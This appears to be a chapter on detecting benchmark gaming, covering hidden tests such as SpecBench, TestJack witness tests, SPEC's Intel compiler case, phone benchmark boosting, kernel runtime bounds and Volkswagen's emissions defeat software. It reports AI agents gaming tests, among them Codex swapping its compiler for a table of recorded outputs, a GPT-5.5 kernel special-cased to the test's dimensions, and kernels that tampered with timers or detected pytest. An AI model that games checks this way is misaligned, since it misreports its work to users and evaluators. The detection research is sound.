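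### Hidden tests that combine features

Hidden tests can measure how much an agent's visible score overstates the quality of its code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with written requirements and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, separate visible tests covered joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test might require all three in one query.

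Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

A reference solution passed both sets for every task, so a perfect score was possible. The experiments consisted of about 2,000 runs with the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. In each run, the agent could use the visible tests to revise its code repeatedly.

Nearly all the models came close to a full score on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though even the strongest had some gap. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for better versions. It used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, so the figures may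 not apply to current models.

Larger tasks produced larger gaps. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points, but on those above 25,000 lines it reached 100. The increase is clearest among the worst runs. The gap that one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

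Codex built a "compiler" that looked up recorded outputs instead of compiling. Codex first ran the visible test programs through a real compiler, GCC, and recorded their outputs in a 2,900-line table. When its own "compiler" received source code, it calculated a checksum of the code, used that to find the recorded output, and produced a program that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. This is version A on a large scale, and renaming a variable in any of the visible tests would also have exposed it.

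Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the version with the highest visible score, so it discarded the compiler in favour of the table. If it had selected by hidden score, it would have kept the compiler, but the hidden tests would then have become part of the agent's target, and the researchers would have needed new ones for the final measurement.

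Deliberate tricks like this were rare in the programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected. A more typical failure was a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share the information they needed. When a query joined two tables and then grouped the rows, the grouping code could not find the columns from the second table. The database had no code for recognising a test, and Zhao and colleagues do not consider it a deliberate exploit.

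This makes "reward hacking gap" a questionable name. The hidden tests may simply be harder, because combining features is harder than building them separately. Zhao and colleagues reply that the written requirements already cover every combination, so a program that meets them should have no gap. That justifies calling the programs incomplete, but it doesn't show that the agents exploited the tests.

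Their experiment with extra visible tests supports the more innocent explanation for some tasks. When the agent could see tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been capable of much better work than the original tests required. But on the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. In those cases the agent apparently found the combinations too difficult, even when it could see tests for them.

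A C compiler that Zhao and colleagues tested separately gives further reason for caution. Claude Opus 4.6 had written its 186,000 lines under human supervision, using a large public collection of test programs and none from SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The public collection contained only valid programs, so nobody had checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. This is the same kind of fault as in version C, on a much larger scale.

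A small gap can also mislead, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero, as some of the agents' broken compilers did. The hidden score is therefore a better guide than the gap to whether a program works. *EvilGenie* found that hidden tests added little on short programming problems.

An earlier study by the same team, included in an appendix, used hidden measurements to test speed. Agents optimised 43 GPU kernels and could see how fast each ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into complete AI training programs. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster by itself but either failed in the larger program or did not speed up training. The researchers count all of these cases as reward hacking, which is too broad, because a real improvement to a kernel that takes up 1% of training time may have too small an effect on the total to measure.

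### A new test for each suspicion

Someone who writes hidden tests in advance has to guess where solutions will go wrong. Yao and colleagues instead built TestJack, a system that examines each passing solution and writes new tests for the faults it suspects. They call a successful one a witness test. It has to meet three conditions:

- It checks something that the task's instructions require.
- The reference solution passes it.
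- The agent's solution fails it.

An auditor who relied only on the instructions might misread them. They might think that the surcharge starts at exactly 30 kg and write a test that expects 59 instead of 49. The reference solution would fail this test, so an auditor who also checked tests against that solution would discard the test. Relying only on the reference solution is also risky, because every program makes some choices that the instructions leave open. The reference solution would pass a test that required 2.5 for a parcel of −1 kg, but a program that sensibly reports an error would fail it.

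Yao and colleagues express this in terms of three sets of behaviour. T is what the official tests check, P is what the instructions require, and S is everything the reference solution does. They assume that

T ⊆ P ⊆ S.

A passing solution can still have faults in the part of P outside T, such as the price of a 40 kg parcel. The part of S outside P, such as the price of a negative weight, should not count against the solution.

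One AI agent carries out the audit in five steps:

1. It sets up three copies of the project, one with the agent's solution, one with the reference solution and one unchanged. If an official test passes on the unchanged copy, it proves nothing about the solution.
2. It divides the instructions into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover.
3. It looks for code that the official tests never run, for the shortcuts described earlier, such as hard-coded answers and environment sniffing, and for ordinary errors. It also makes small deliberate changes to the code to see whether the official tests notice, a technique called mutation testing.
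4. It writes a test for each suspected fault and runs it on both solutions.
5. It reports what is wrong, which requirement the fault violates and why the official tests missed it.

A second agent then reviews the tests against the instructions alone and rejects any that require something the instructions don't. TestJack refutes the solution if it fails at least one remaining test. This verdict is easier to check than a language model's opinion of the code, because anyone who doubts it can rerun the failed test.

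For the parcel function, this single test would be a witness against all three faulty versions:

```python
import subprocess, sys

def test_heavy_parcel():
    code = "from parcel import price; print(float(price(40)))"
    run = subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-c", code],
                         capture_output=True, text=True)
    assert float(run.stdout) == 74
```

The test catches version B only because it starts a separate Python program in which pytest is not loaded. TestJack works in the benchmark's own test environment, so an auditing agent would think to do this only if it already suspected environment sniffing.

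### What TestJack found

Yao and colleagues collected 8,862 attempts at five benchmarks by recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 4,487 passed the official tests. TestJack refuted 1,545 of the passing attempts (34.4%), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
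| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

The average depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied four-fifths of the refuted solutions. Without it, the share falls to 18.6%. The figure for SWE-Marathon comes from only two tasks. The models also differed between benchmarks, since all solutions for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro came from one version of GPT-5.6.

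The high rate on DeepSWE is still surprising, because its tasks and tests were written from scratch to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks had inherited from public projects. The rate may be high partly because long, detailed instructions give an agent more chances to miss something. Yao and colleagues tell their auditing agent to expect between 15 and 60 separate requirements in a task. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of violating each of 40 requirements, it will violate at least one in 33% of its solutions.

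Auditing every solution in full takes a lot of work, so Yao and colleagues also tried a lighter variant on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. An agent first reads each task and adds tests for requirements that the official tests don't cover. TestJack then audits up to three randomly chosen solutions per task and runs any witness test it finds on all the others, because rerunning a test takes much less work than writing a good one.

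On one DeepSWE task, which asked for a new way to store web cookies, 42 solutions passed the official tests. Tests that the agent wrote using only the task description eliminated 11 of them. Audits of three of the remaining solutions produced four more tests, which eliminated another 13.

Across the three benchmarks, the cheaper variant found 72.4% of the solutions that the full audit had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. The tests written before anyone looked at a solution found only 13.4% of them. SWE-ABS, an earlier method that also strengthens tests in advance, found 9.9%. Both results suggest that even a careful set of hidden tests will miss most of these faults if nobody looks at the solutions first.

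The full audit had refuted fewer than half of the 1,863 solutions that the cheaper variant rejected, a precision of 49.2%. In the other cases, about 950, the full audit may have missed a real fault, or the cheaper variant may have rejected a solution that followed a reasonable reading of unclear instructions. Yao and colleagues mostly attribute the disagreements to unclear instructions, and found at least one ambiguous requirement in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. Precision here measures only agreement with the full audit, which can itself be wrong, so the true share of faulty solutions could be above or below 34.4%.

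Their rule for ambiguous cases can also err in both directions. If the instructions state a requirement outright, every solution that violates it counts as faulty. If the instructions only imply it, a violation counts unless more than half of the models usually skip that requirement. This exception protects agents from requirements that only the task's author could have known. But it also excuses a shortcut that most models take, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may deliberately skip a requirement they understand because no test rewards meeting it.

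The method needs an existing correct solution. Benchmarks have one, but a company that asks an agent for new software usually doesn't. The company can still list its requirements and write tests for the neglected ones, although a person has to check that each test expects the right answer. An older program or a small independent implementation can help with some requirements.

### Oversights and shortcuts

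The published totals do not separate shortcuts from requirements that the agent overlooked, so the 34.4% should not be read as a rate of cheating. Most of the cases Yao and colleagues describe in detail look like oversights. In the cookie task, nine solutions accepted the new cookie store when a program set up its connection but crashed when the program passed the store along with an individual request. Another solution lost a security setting when it copied cookies from an older format.

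A solution for the music server Navidrome is a clearer example. The task was to record each album's image files, and the instructions specified a new database column to hold them. GPT-5.6 wrote the code to find the images but never created the column, so the server could not save the results. The only official test checked whether the program had found a file called `cover.jpg`, and it ran just 6.7% of the lines that the agent had added. Navidrome's existing tests would have caught the fault, but the benchmark didn't use them.

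Yao and colleagues label a solution for the library website Open Library as reward hacking, but even there they are careful about the motive. The program had to move readers' notes to another record, where some might clash, and report how many it could not move. The official test contained exactly one clash. The agent's code always reported one failure, however many there were, and cancelled the whole move instead of moving the notes that did not clash.

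The constant 1 looks like a hard-coded answer, but the instructions illustrated the rule with an example that had "one failure", and a reader could take the instructions to mean that any clash should cancel the move. Yao and colleagues therefore rely on other evidence that the code was wrong, including a test with one note that clashed and another that the program could have moved. They make no claim about whether the model intended to exploit the test or knew what it contained.

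## Results that are too good or out of line

Renaming a benchmark, editing it and writing new tests all take work, so an organisation that publishes thousands of results cannot check every one this way. It can look first at results that are out of line with related ones, such as the same computer's scores on other tests, or that are better than the hardware can physically achieve.

### Intel's compiler and one test in ten

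SPEC's CPU 2017 benchmarks include xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. According to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, SPEC added a note in February 2024 to more than 2,600 published results, mostly for servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler sped up xalancbmk by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". It kept the results in its database as a historical record but no longer publishes new ones that use the optimisation.

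ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* showed the effect by comparing two published results. SPEC (2023) lists one for an HPE server with Xeon 8490H processors and a 2022 version of the compiler, which now carries the note. The other is for a Dell server with newer Xeon 8580 processors and a later compiler without the optimisation, which SPEC (2023) lists from December of that year. Both servers had 120 cores of nearly the same design, but the newer processor runs at a higher clock speed, so ServeTheHome expected it to win every test. Higher scores are better:

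| Test | HPE, older processor and compiler | Dell, newer processor and compiler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| perlbench | 755 | 805 | +7% |
| gcc | 697 | 824 | +18% |
| mcf | 1,410 | 1,520 | +8% |
| omnetpp | 528 | 618 | +17% |
| **xalancbmk** | **1,700** | **1,410** | **−17%** |
| x264 | 2,020 | 2,130 | +5% |
| deepsjeng | 747 | 769 | +3% |
| leela | 707 | 727 | +3% |
| exchange2 | 1,700 | 2,160 | +27% |
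| xz | 484 | 524 | +8% |

On the nine other tests, the Dell server was about 10% faster on average. If it would also have been 10% faster on xalancbmk under equal conditions, the HPE server would have scored about 1,280 without the optimisation. It actually scored 1,700, which suggests that the optimisation raised its score by about a third.

SPEC's overall score is the geometric mean of ten tests, so a rise of a third in one test raises the overall score by only about 3% (1.33^(1/10) ≈ 1.03). The Linux website Phoronix estimated that the overall score rose by about 4% for this version of the suite and 9% for the version that times a single copy of each program, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. If the 9% rise comes entirely from one test, that test's score must have more than doubled (1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4). Anyone looking for outliers therefore has to compare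 the scores of individual tests.

Even then, an outlier is only a reason to investigate. In the table, exchange2 is also out of line, because its 27% gain is larger than the 14% increase in the processor's maximum clock speed. The Dell server also had faster memory and a much larger cache, but exchange2 is the only one of the ten tests that used Intel's Fortran compiler, so an improvement in that compiler may be the reason. SPEC has not objected to the exchange2 score.

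The comparison also needs some results without the shortcut. If most of the published results for a processor use the same compiler, those results all share its boost, and a high xalancbmk score looks normal. The drop appeared only when Intel released a compiler without the optimisation. A tester who suspected this earlier could have compiled the tests with another company's compiler and compared the pattern of scores.

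It isn't publicly known whether an odd score started SPEC's investigation. In its note, SPEC does not explain how it discovered the optimisation or exactly what the compiler did. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit, which the note does not mention. TechRadar asked SPEC and Intel for more information, and neither replied immediately. ServeTheHome suspected that SPEC had known for some time, because SPEC added the notes only after Intel had removed the optimisation.

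A commenter on ServeTheHome's first report offered an innocent explanation. Compiler developers run the same test programs before every release, so their compilers gradually become tuned to those programs without anyone intending to cheat. This probably happens often, but it fits SPEC's ruling poorly. Gradual tuning might adapt a compiler to xalancbmk's code, but SPEC said the compiler also used knowledge of the data.

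### When a general technique produces the outlier

A score can also stand out because a legitimate technique suits one test particularly well. SPEC's first suite, released in 1989, included matrix300, which multiplied 300-by-300 matrices. SPEC measured speed relative to the VAX-11/780, an older minicomputer, and scores on matrix300 reached about 700. The textbook supplement *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* says that a user who expected other programs to run 700 times faster than on a VAX "would likely be very disappointed".

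The high scores came from a technique called blocking. A simple program for multiplying matrices fetches the same numbers from main memory many times. Blocking divides the matrices into squares that fit in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and does as much as possible with each square before fetching the next. The processor still does 300³, or 27 million, multiplications, but it spends much less time waiting for data.

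Blocking speeds up any program that multiplies large matrices, so a compiler can use it without recognising matrix300. Mashey (1995) wrote in a newsgroup post that compiler writers make "frenzied efforts to crack" benchmarks, but that natural improvements in compilers sometimes defeat a benchmark too, and he gave matrix300 as the example. There was also some targeting. On one IBM workstation, the testers compiled matrix300 and another small numerical test, nasa7, with options they did not use for the rest of the suite.

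SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite. That was sensible whether or not anyone had cheated, because one extreme score distorts the overall result. The textbook supplement includes an exercise in which an optimiser makes one of ten tests 50 times faster. If that test originally took a fifth of the total time, the suite now takes 0.8 + 0.2/50 = 0.804 of the original time, so it runs 24% faster. The geometric mean of the ten scores rises by 48%, since 50^(1/10) ≈ 1.48.

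A similar problem arose with eqntott, another early SPEC test, which converted logical equations into truth tables. It looped through lists of 16-bit numbers. Some compilers made the processor fetch 64 bits at once and keep the extra numbers for the next rounds, so one fetch replaced four. SPEC considered this legitimate if the compiler did it correctly, but acknowledged that it helped eqntott more than most programs, and compared it to the matrix300 case.

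The eqntott and xalancbmk cases would look much the same in a table of results, with one score rising far more than the others. SPEC accepted the eqntott technique because it worked on any program with the same kind of data, and rejected the xalancbmk one because it didn't apply widely enough. Making that judgement requires examining the compiler or trying it on new programs.

Replacing the tests makes tuning for the old ones less useful, whatever its origin. Three-quarters of the benchmarks in SPEC CPU 2026 are new and the rest have heavily revised workloads, according to ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers*.

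### Watching the processor instead of the score

A phone's benchmark score is often a poor guide to cheating, but its processor's behaviour can reveal it. In *They're (Almost) All Dirty*, Shimpi and Klug (2013) reported how 13 phones and tablets responded to seven benchmarks. A processor normally raises its clock speed gradually as its workload grows, so they looked for devices that went straight to maximum speed, with every core switched on, as soon as a benchmark opened.

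Eight of the 13 devices, all from Asus, HTC, LG or Samsung, did this for at least one benchmark. All eight boosted AnTuTu and seven boosted Vellamo, but only two boosted Geekbench 3. The Motorola, Nvidia and Google Nexus devices boosted none of the benchmarks.

The boost usually had little effect on the score. On Samsung's Galaxy Note 3, the processor benchmark AndEBench scored 4.4% higher than a newer version that ran the same test under a different package name. Some of that difference came from how the developers had compiled the two versions. The graphics benchmark Basemark X gained 3.3% on-screen and 10% off-screen. The processor never exceeded its normal maximum speed, so the phone saved only the time it would have spent speeding up.

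Comparing phones with the same chip would not have reliably revealed such small gains. The Note 3 scored about 10% higher than Asus's Padfone Infinity in 3DMark, where only the Note 3 boosted its performance. But the Note 3 also led by 13% in GFXBench, where neither phone did. The phones' different graphics drivers and amounts of memory may account for the whole gap.

A tester who watches the processor also doesn't need to know the trigger. Shimpi and Klug expected manufacturers to stop checking app names and start recognising a benchmark's code or behaviour. Renaming the benchmark would then fail to expose the cheating, but a phone that ran at full speed while idle would still look odd.

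Reviewers can test only a few devices themselves, so Geekbench's developers relied on the reports their detector attached to users' uploaded results. The detector caught ten devices, and the developers removed those devices' Android 4.3 results from Geekbench's public chart and listed the exclusions there.

The reports also covered the same models running different software. The boost was absent up to Android 4.2.2, so the hardware alone could not explain it. A software update may have added Geekbench to the Galaxy S4's list of favoured benchmarks, which would explain why the phone was among the ten although Shimpi and Klug had found no Geekbench boost on it a few months earlier. They had noticed that manufacturers changed these lists over time.

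The organisers of a coding benchmark may receive many agent-written programs for the same task, and they can compare how long each one takes, how much memory it uses and which files it opens. A program that finishes ten times faster than all the others, or that opens a file of test cases, deserves a closer look. This comparison won't reveal a shortcut that most of the agents take, just as the xalancbmk scores looked normal while most servers used the same compiler.

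### What the hardware can physically do

Auditors can check the running time of code written for speed against the limits of the hardware, without comparing it to other programs. Any program has to move a certain amount of data and do a certain amount of arithmetic, and a chip has a maximum rate for each. Engineers call the resulting minimum time the speed-of-light bound.

Suppose that the parcel company prices a billion parcels on a graphics chip. Each weight and each price takes up 4 bytes, so the chip has to read 4 billion bytes and write another 4 billion. Each price needs up to four operations (a multiplication, a comparison and two additions). If the chip can move 4.8 trillion bytes and do 60 trillion operations per second, then:

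- moving the data takes at least 8 × 10⁹ / (4.8 × 10¹²) seconds, or 1.67 milliseconds
- the arithmetic takes at least 4 × 10⁹ / (6 × 10¹³) seconds, or 0.07 milliseconds

The chip can do both at the same time, so the minimum is the larger of the two, 1.67 milliseconds. In general,

T_min = max(operations / operations per second, bytes / bytes per second).

A program that reports a time of 0.01 milliseconds can't have read all the weights and written all the prices. Either the timer is wrong, the program skipped some of the work, or the bound includes work that a correct program can avoid.

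Lin and colleagues built a tool that calculates such bounds automatically for the problems in SOL-ExecBench, which run on Nvidia's B200 chip. One problem multiplies two matrices and adds the result to existing data. Its bound is 0.06 milliseconds, the time needed for the arithmetic, because moving the required data, about 126 million bytes, takes only 0.016 milliseconds.

The bound is more informative than the usual measure, the speedup over an existing program written with the AI library PyTorch. Some PyTorch programs are far from the bound, so a large speedup may be legitimate. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the bound. A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the bound.

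They therefore score each kernel by

S = 1 / (1 + (T − T_min) / (T_base − T_min)),

where T is the kernel's time and T_base is the time of an optimised program that they use as a baseline. If T_min is 50 and T_base is 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that takes 50 scores 1. At 40, the formula would give 1.25, which should be impossible. When a kernel beats the bound, Lin and colleagues check both the kernel for shortcuts and the bound for errors.

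The bound can be wrong because the tool uses only the size of the data, not its values. If the data contains many repeated values, a program may legitimately do less work than the tool assumes. A program can also beat the bound by using lower precision, because 16-bit numbers take half the memory of 32-bit ones and the chip can process them faster.

In *CANN Bench*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to Huawei's Ascend chips. For each of 1,060 test cases, they calculated a minimum time based on which of six chip parts, all working simultaneously, would take longest if the work were arranged as well as possible. Data movement set the limit in 63% of cases. They state that no real implementation can beat this limit, but that is true only if they have counted no avoidable work. It is safer to check the limit as well, as Lin and colleagues do.

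### Shortcuts that stay above the bound

Beating the bound is strong evidence of a problem, but most shortcuts don't produce results that beat it. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions for reward hacking. Of these, 259 used lower precision, 134 replaced functions that measure time, 100 moved work to a queue that the timer did not cover, and 67 reused stored outputs. These submissions were flagged by runtime checks and by a language model that read the code, not by the bound.

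A shortcut can usually make a kernel much faster without taking it below the minimum possible runtime. The median score of the agents' accepted kernels was 0.732, which means that they had closed about 63% of the gap between the baseline and that minimum. If a kernel without a shortcut takes five times the minimum, a shortcut can make it four times faster and the runtime will still be possible.

Some shortcuts can match the bound exactly. In the parcel example, suppose that a program stores the billion prices during the correctness check and copies them to a new list in every timed run. It reads 4 billion bytes and writes 4 billion, the same as a program that calculates the prices, so its minimum time is also 1.67 milliseconds and it would look like a perfect kernel. Copying a stored answer is much easier to detect when the task is to multiply large matrices, because the copy skips the arithmetic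 that sets the bound.

Lin and colleagues' harness therefore has several other defences. It gives the kernel a fresh copy of the input at a new address in each timed run, checks the output on several random inputs and confirms that nobody has replaced the timing functions. It also counts the program's threads and forbids additional work queues, which may slow down some legitimate programs. A person reviews any submission that might become the new baseline.

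The harness also clears the chip's cache before each timed run and fixes the clock speed. Otherwise, a legitimate kernel might beat the calculated limit, because data left in the cache doesn't have to come from main memory and a faster clock lets the chip do more arithmetic per second.

### KernelBench and a slow baseline

KernelBench is an older benchmark of 250 problems that scores kernels by their speedup over PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Stanford University, re-examined it with seven recent models. Each model had five attempts at each problem, without feedback, and its fastest correct kernel counted. Under the standard rules, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.43×. After two corrections, its average fell to 0.88×, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. The other six models did worse.

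Most of the difference came from an unfair comparison rather than from cheating. KernelBench ran PyTorch in its default mode for 32-bit numbers. Recent Nvidia chips can multiply matrices faster in a mode called TF32, which is slightly less precise and takes one line of code to enable. A model could therefore appear to beat PyTorch just by enabling TF32. For problems that combine several operations, enabling it in the baseline too reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88.

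The other correction was to test the kernels on new inputs. KernelBench used random numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also tried the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and rejected any kernel that gave a wrong result. On problems with a single operation, this reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

The highest speedup in the benchmark was 374, for a kernel by GPT-5.5 that was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. All of KernelBench's inputs for this problem were positive. The kernel returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the test, and did the work properly for any other dimensions.

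A simple calculation would have exposed this kernel. The input contained 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of 4 bytes each, so reading them and writing the results means moving 12.9 billion bytes. The Nvidia H200 chip in the experiment can move 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel that did the work could be 374 times faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second on this very simple job. If PyTorch took 3 milliseconds, which would be near the limit, the kernel took 0.008 milliseconds.

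Zhang and colleagues caught the kernel by changing the signs of the inputs. Changing only the dimensions, as some earlier work had done, would not have exposed it, because the kernel would have switched to its correct code.

But a large speedup can have a legitimate explanation. Another GPT-5.5 kernel calculated GELU, a function common in AI models, 8.5 times faster than PyTorch and gave correct results on all four kinds of input. PyTorch used seven kernels, each of which read from and wrote to main memory. GPT-5.5 combined them into one, which cut memory traffic about sevenfold and explains most of the speedup.

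For three other problems, speedups of 30 to 200 times were mathematically legitimate. One problem reduced each row to its largest number, then subtracted the row's average. Because each row by then held only one number, the result was always zero, and a program that returned zeros without reading the input was correct for every input. A bound that counted every operation in the original program would have wrongly marked such a solution as impossible. Zhang and colleagues removed all three problems.

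Not every failure on the new inputs indicates cheating, either. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a new one. Some of these kernels contained ordinary numerical errors. One calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, a well-known mistake that caused large errors only when the inputs became larger or smaller.

After both corrections, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code, and both flagged the same six kernels. A manual review found that four were shortcuts and two were legitimate. At least four shortcuts had therefore passed the new inputs with plausible speeds, and one or both models may have missed others.

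### Ordinary results from the parcel functions

None of the three faulty parcel functions has a suspicious test score. Versions A, B and C each pass all six tests, as does the correct function. A perfect score is unusual on a hard benchmark, but the company should expect one here.

Their speed doesn't help detect them either. Version A rebuilds its table of answers for every parcel, so it may well be slower than the correct function. Version B spends extra time looking for pytest. Version C skips one comparison, which saves a tiny amount of time. A processor can do the arithmetic for one price in a few billionths of a second, but Python takes many times longer just to call the function, so every version takes far longer than the physical minimum.

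For correctness, the nearest equivalent to a speed-of-light bound on runtime is a test that an honest program can't pass, such as the contradictory tests in *IMPOSSIBLEBENCH*. Passing such a test is as suspicious as running faster than the bound allows. Ordinary tests have no such limit, because an honest program can pass all of them.

A sudden improvement during an agent's work can be another warning. Codex's visible score nearly doubled when it replaced its genuine C compiler with a table of recorded outputs, and that jump would have given a tester good reason to read the new code. With the parcel function there may be no jump, because an agent can write any of the three versions on its first attempt and pass every test.

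## Reading the artifact and disabling parts of it

A tester can use an odd result to decide where to look, but has to read the program to find out what the product does when it recognises a test. Outsiders rarely have the source code of a phone or a car, so they have to work from the finished product. A program written by an agent is easier to read because the customer usually receives the source code. A tester who can edit the program can also disable part of it and see what changes.

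### The Galaxy S4's list of benchmarks

In 2013 a user of the graphics forum Beyond3D claimed that the international version of Samsung's Galaxy S4 ran its graphics chip at 533 MHz in certain benchmarks but at no more than 480 MHz in all other apps. Klug and Shimpi (2013), in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, checked this with a command that printed the chip's current speed. The chip ran at 480 MHz in even the most demanding games, but at 532 MHz in the benchmarks AnTuTu, Quadrant and GLBenchmark 2.5.1.

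A newer version of GLBenchmark, renamed GFXBench 2.7, got no boost. Its developer confirmed that the low-level tests in the two versions were identical, so running both gave a paired comparison without any preparation. In a test of how many triangles the chip could draw, the old version averaged 43.2 million per second over five runs and the new one 37.9 million, a difference of 14%.

The main processor also behaved differently. With the old version open, its fast cores never dropped below 1.2 GHz, even at the menu, whereas with the new version the phone switched to its slower cores at 500 MHz or less. Any app could reach the higher processor speeds if it had enough work to do, but Klug and Shimpi found no game that could reach 532 MHz on the graphics chip, so the graphics boost was the more misleading of the two.

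Klug and Shimpi then looked for the cause by reading the text stored in a system app that controlled the phone's chip speeds. They found the word "BenchmarkBooster" and a list of apps that included three editions of Quadrant, the free version of Linpack, Benchmark Pi and AnTuTu.

Text in a program can be left over from a feature that no longer works, so the list alone didn't prove much. But the app also changed a setting called `boost_mode` from 0 to 1 whenever it gave a program special treatment. The setting changed to 1 when Klug and Shimpi opened Benchmark Pi and returned to 0 when they closed it.

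The phone boosted GLBenchmark 2.5.1 even though it was not on the list. Klug and Shimpi suspected that the benchmark was itself requesting the boost, since the system app could accept such requests, but the benchmark's developer said it wasn't. Someone who only read the list would have missed this benchmark, but speed measurements alone could not have ruled out that the phone was responding to some feature of the workload.

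Samsung replied that the chip's normal maximum was 533 MHz, and that the phone lowered it to 480 MHz for certain games that might overload it. It said the higher speed was available to apps that people usually run in full-screen mode, such as its browser, gallery, camera and video player, and to "certain benchmarking apps". It denied trying to improve benchmark results. Engadget's *Samsung caught boosting benchmark performance numbers on Exynos devices (updated)* pointed out that Samsung's first reply, in Korean, did not explain the "BenchmarkBooster" code. The English reply didn't mention it either.

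In *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, Shimpi and Klug (2013) tested these claims the same day. The browser, gallery and video player never exceeded 266 MHz. The camera reached 532 MHz, but never for more than a second. None of Samsung's own apps turned on `boost_mode`, which apparently raised the phone's heat limits so that benchmarks could stay at the top speed. Both versions of GLBenchmark ran in full-screen mode, but only one got the boost.

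A higher speed needs a higher voltage and produces much more heat, so Samsung had a sound reason to limit the speed of games, as Shimpi and Klug accepted. That is also a good reason not to measure the phone at a speed its games can't use.

### Emissions tests and engine software

Volkswagen's engine software recognised an emissions test from physical conditions. During the test, the car stands on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. A car's engine software doesn't receive the name of the test, so there is no list of names to find. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen's software used these conditions by studying the firmware of an engine controller that Bosch made for Volkswagen and other companies. They also studied Bosch's technical documents, which car-tuning enthusiasts trade online.

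When the engine started, the software assumed that a test was under way if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hPa. These conditions are nearly always true. The software then compared the distance travelled, d, with stored limits for each known test. It stayed in test mode as long as, for at least one test k,

lowₖ(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ highₖ(t) at every time t so far.

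Once the car had gone outside the limits for every test, the software switched to its ordinary mode, which changed the settings for fuel injection and exhaust treatment. In some cases, the car then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. If the software misclassified an ordinary drive as a test, the car merely ran cleanly for a while, but misclassifying a test as an ordinary drive would have exposed the cheating.

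Four versions of the VW Passat firmware, apparently released in December 2014, added another condition to some of the stored tests. Those tests no longer counted as a match if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second, which a driver has no need to do when the car is on rollers. California's regulators were already investigating Volkswagen's emissions at the time.

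To search hundreds of firmware versions, Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff. It uses static analysis, which means examining a program without running it, in four steps:

1. Translate the machine code into readable instructions, and rewrite them so that each variable receives a value only once. This makes it easy to trace where a value came from.
2. Find every place where the code looks up a value on a stored curve.
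3. Pair up the lookups that use the same time but different curves, and whose results serve as the lower and upper limits for one value.
4. Compare each pair of curves with the published emissions tests.

They ran it on 963 firmware versions from the Volkswagen group. It finished 924, in under two minutes each on average, and found the detection code in 406 (44%). In 73 of those, the manufacturer had set all the limits so that no drive could match. The other 333 had at least one active test profile. These figures describe the firmware the researchers could collect, not the cars on the road.

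Detection code is only a trigger, so Contag and colleagues also checked whether it changed anything. They confirmed that it affected the settings for exhaust gas recirculation, which reduces nitrogen oxides, in 247 versions. The true number could be higher, because they automated this check for only one of the engine's systems.

CurveDiff finds only triggers that resemble Volkswagen's, so the researchers had to read the Fiat 500X's firmware by hand to discover that the car used a simple timer. For the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about the length of a standard test, the car could clean its nitrogen oxide trap on a special schedule. After that it cleaned the trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had said publicly that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, which is arguably true of a timer, even though a timer has much the same effect.

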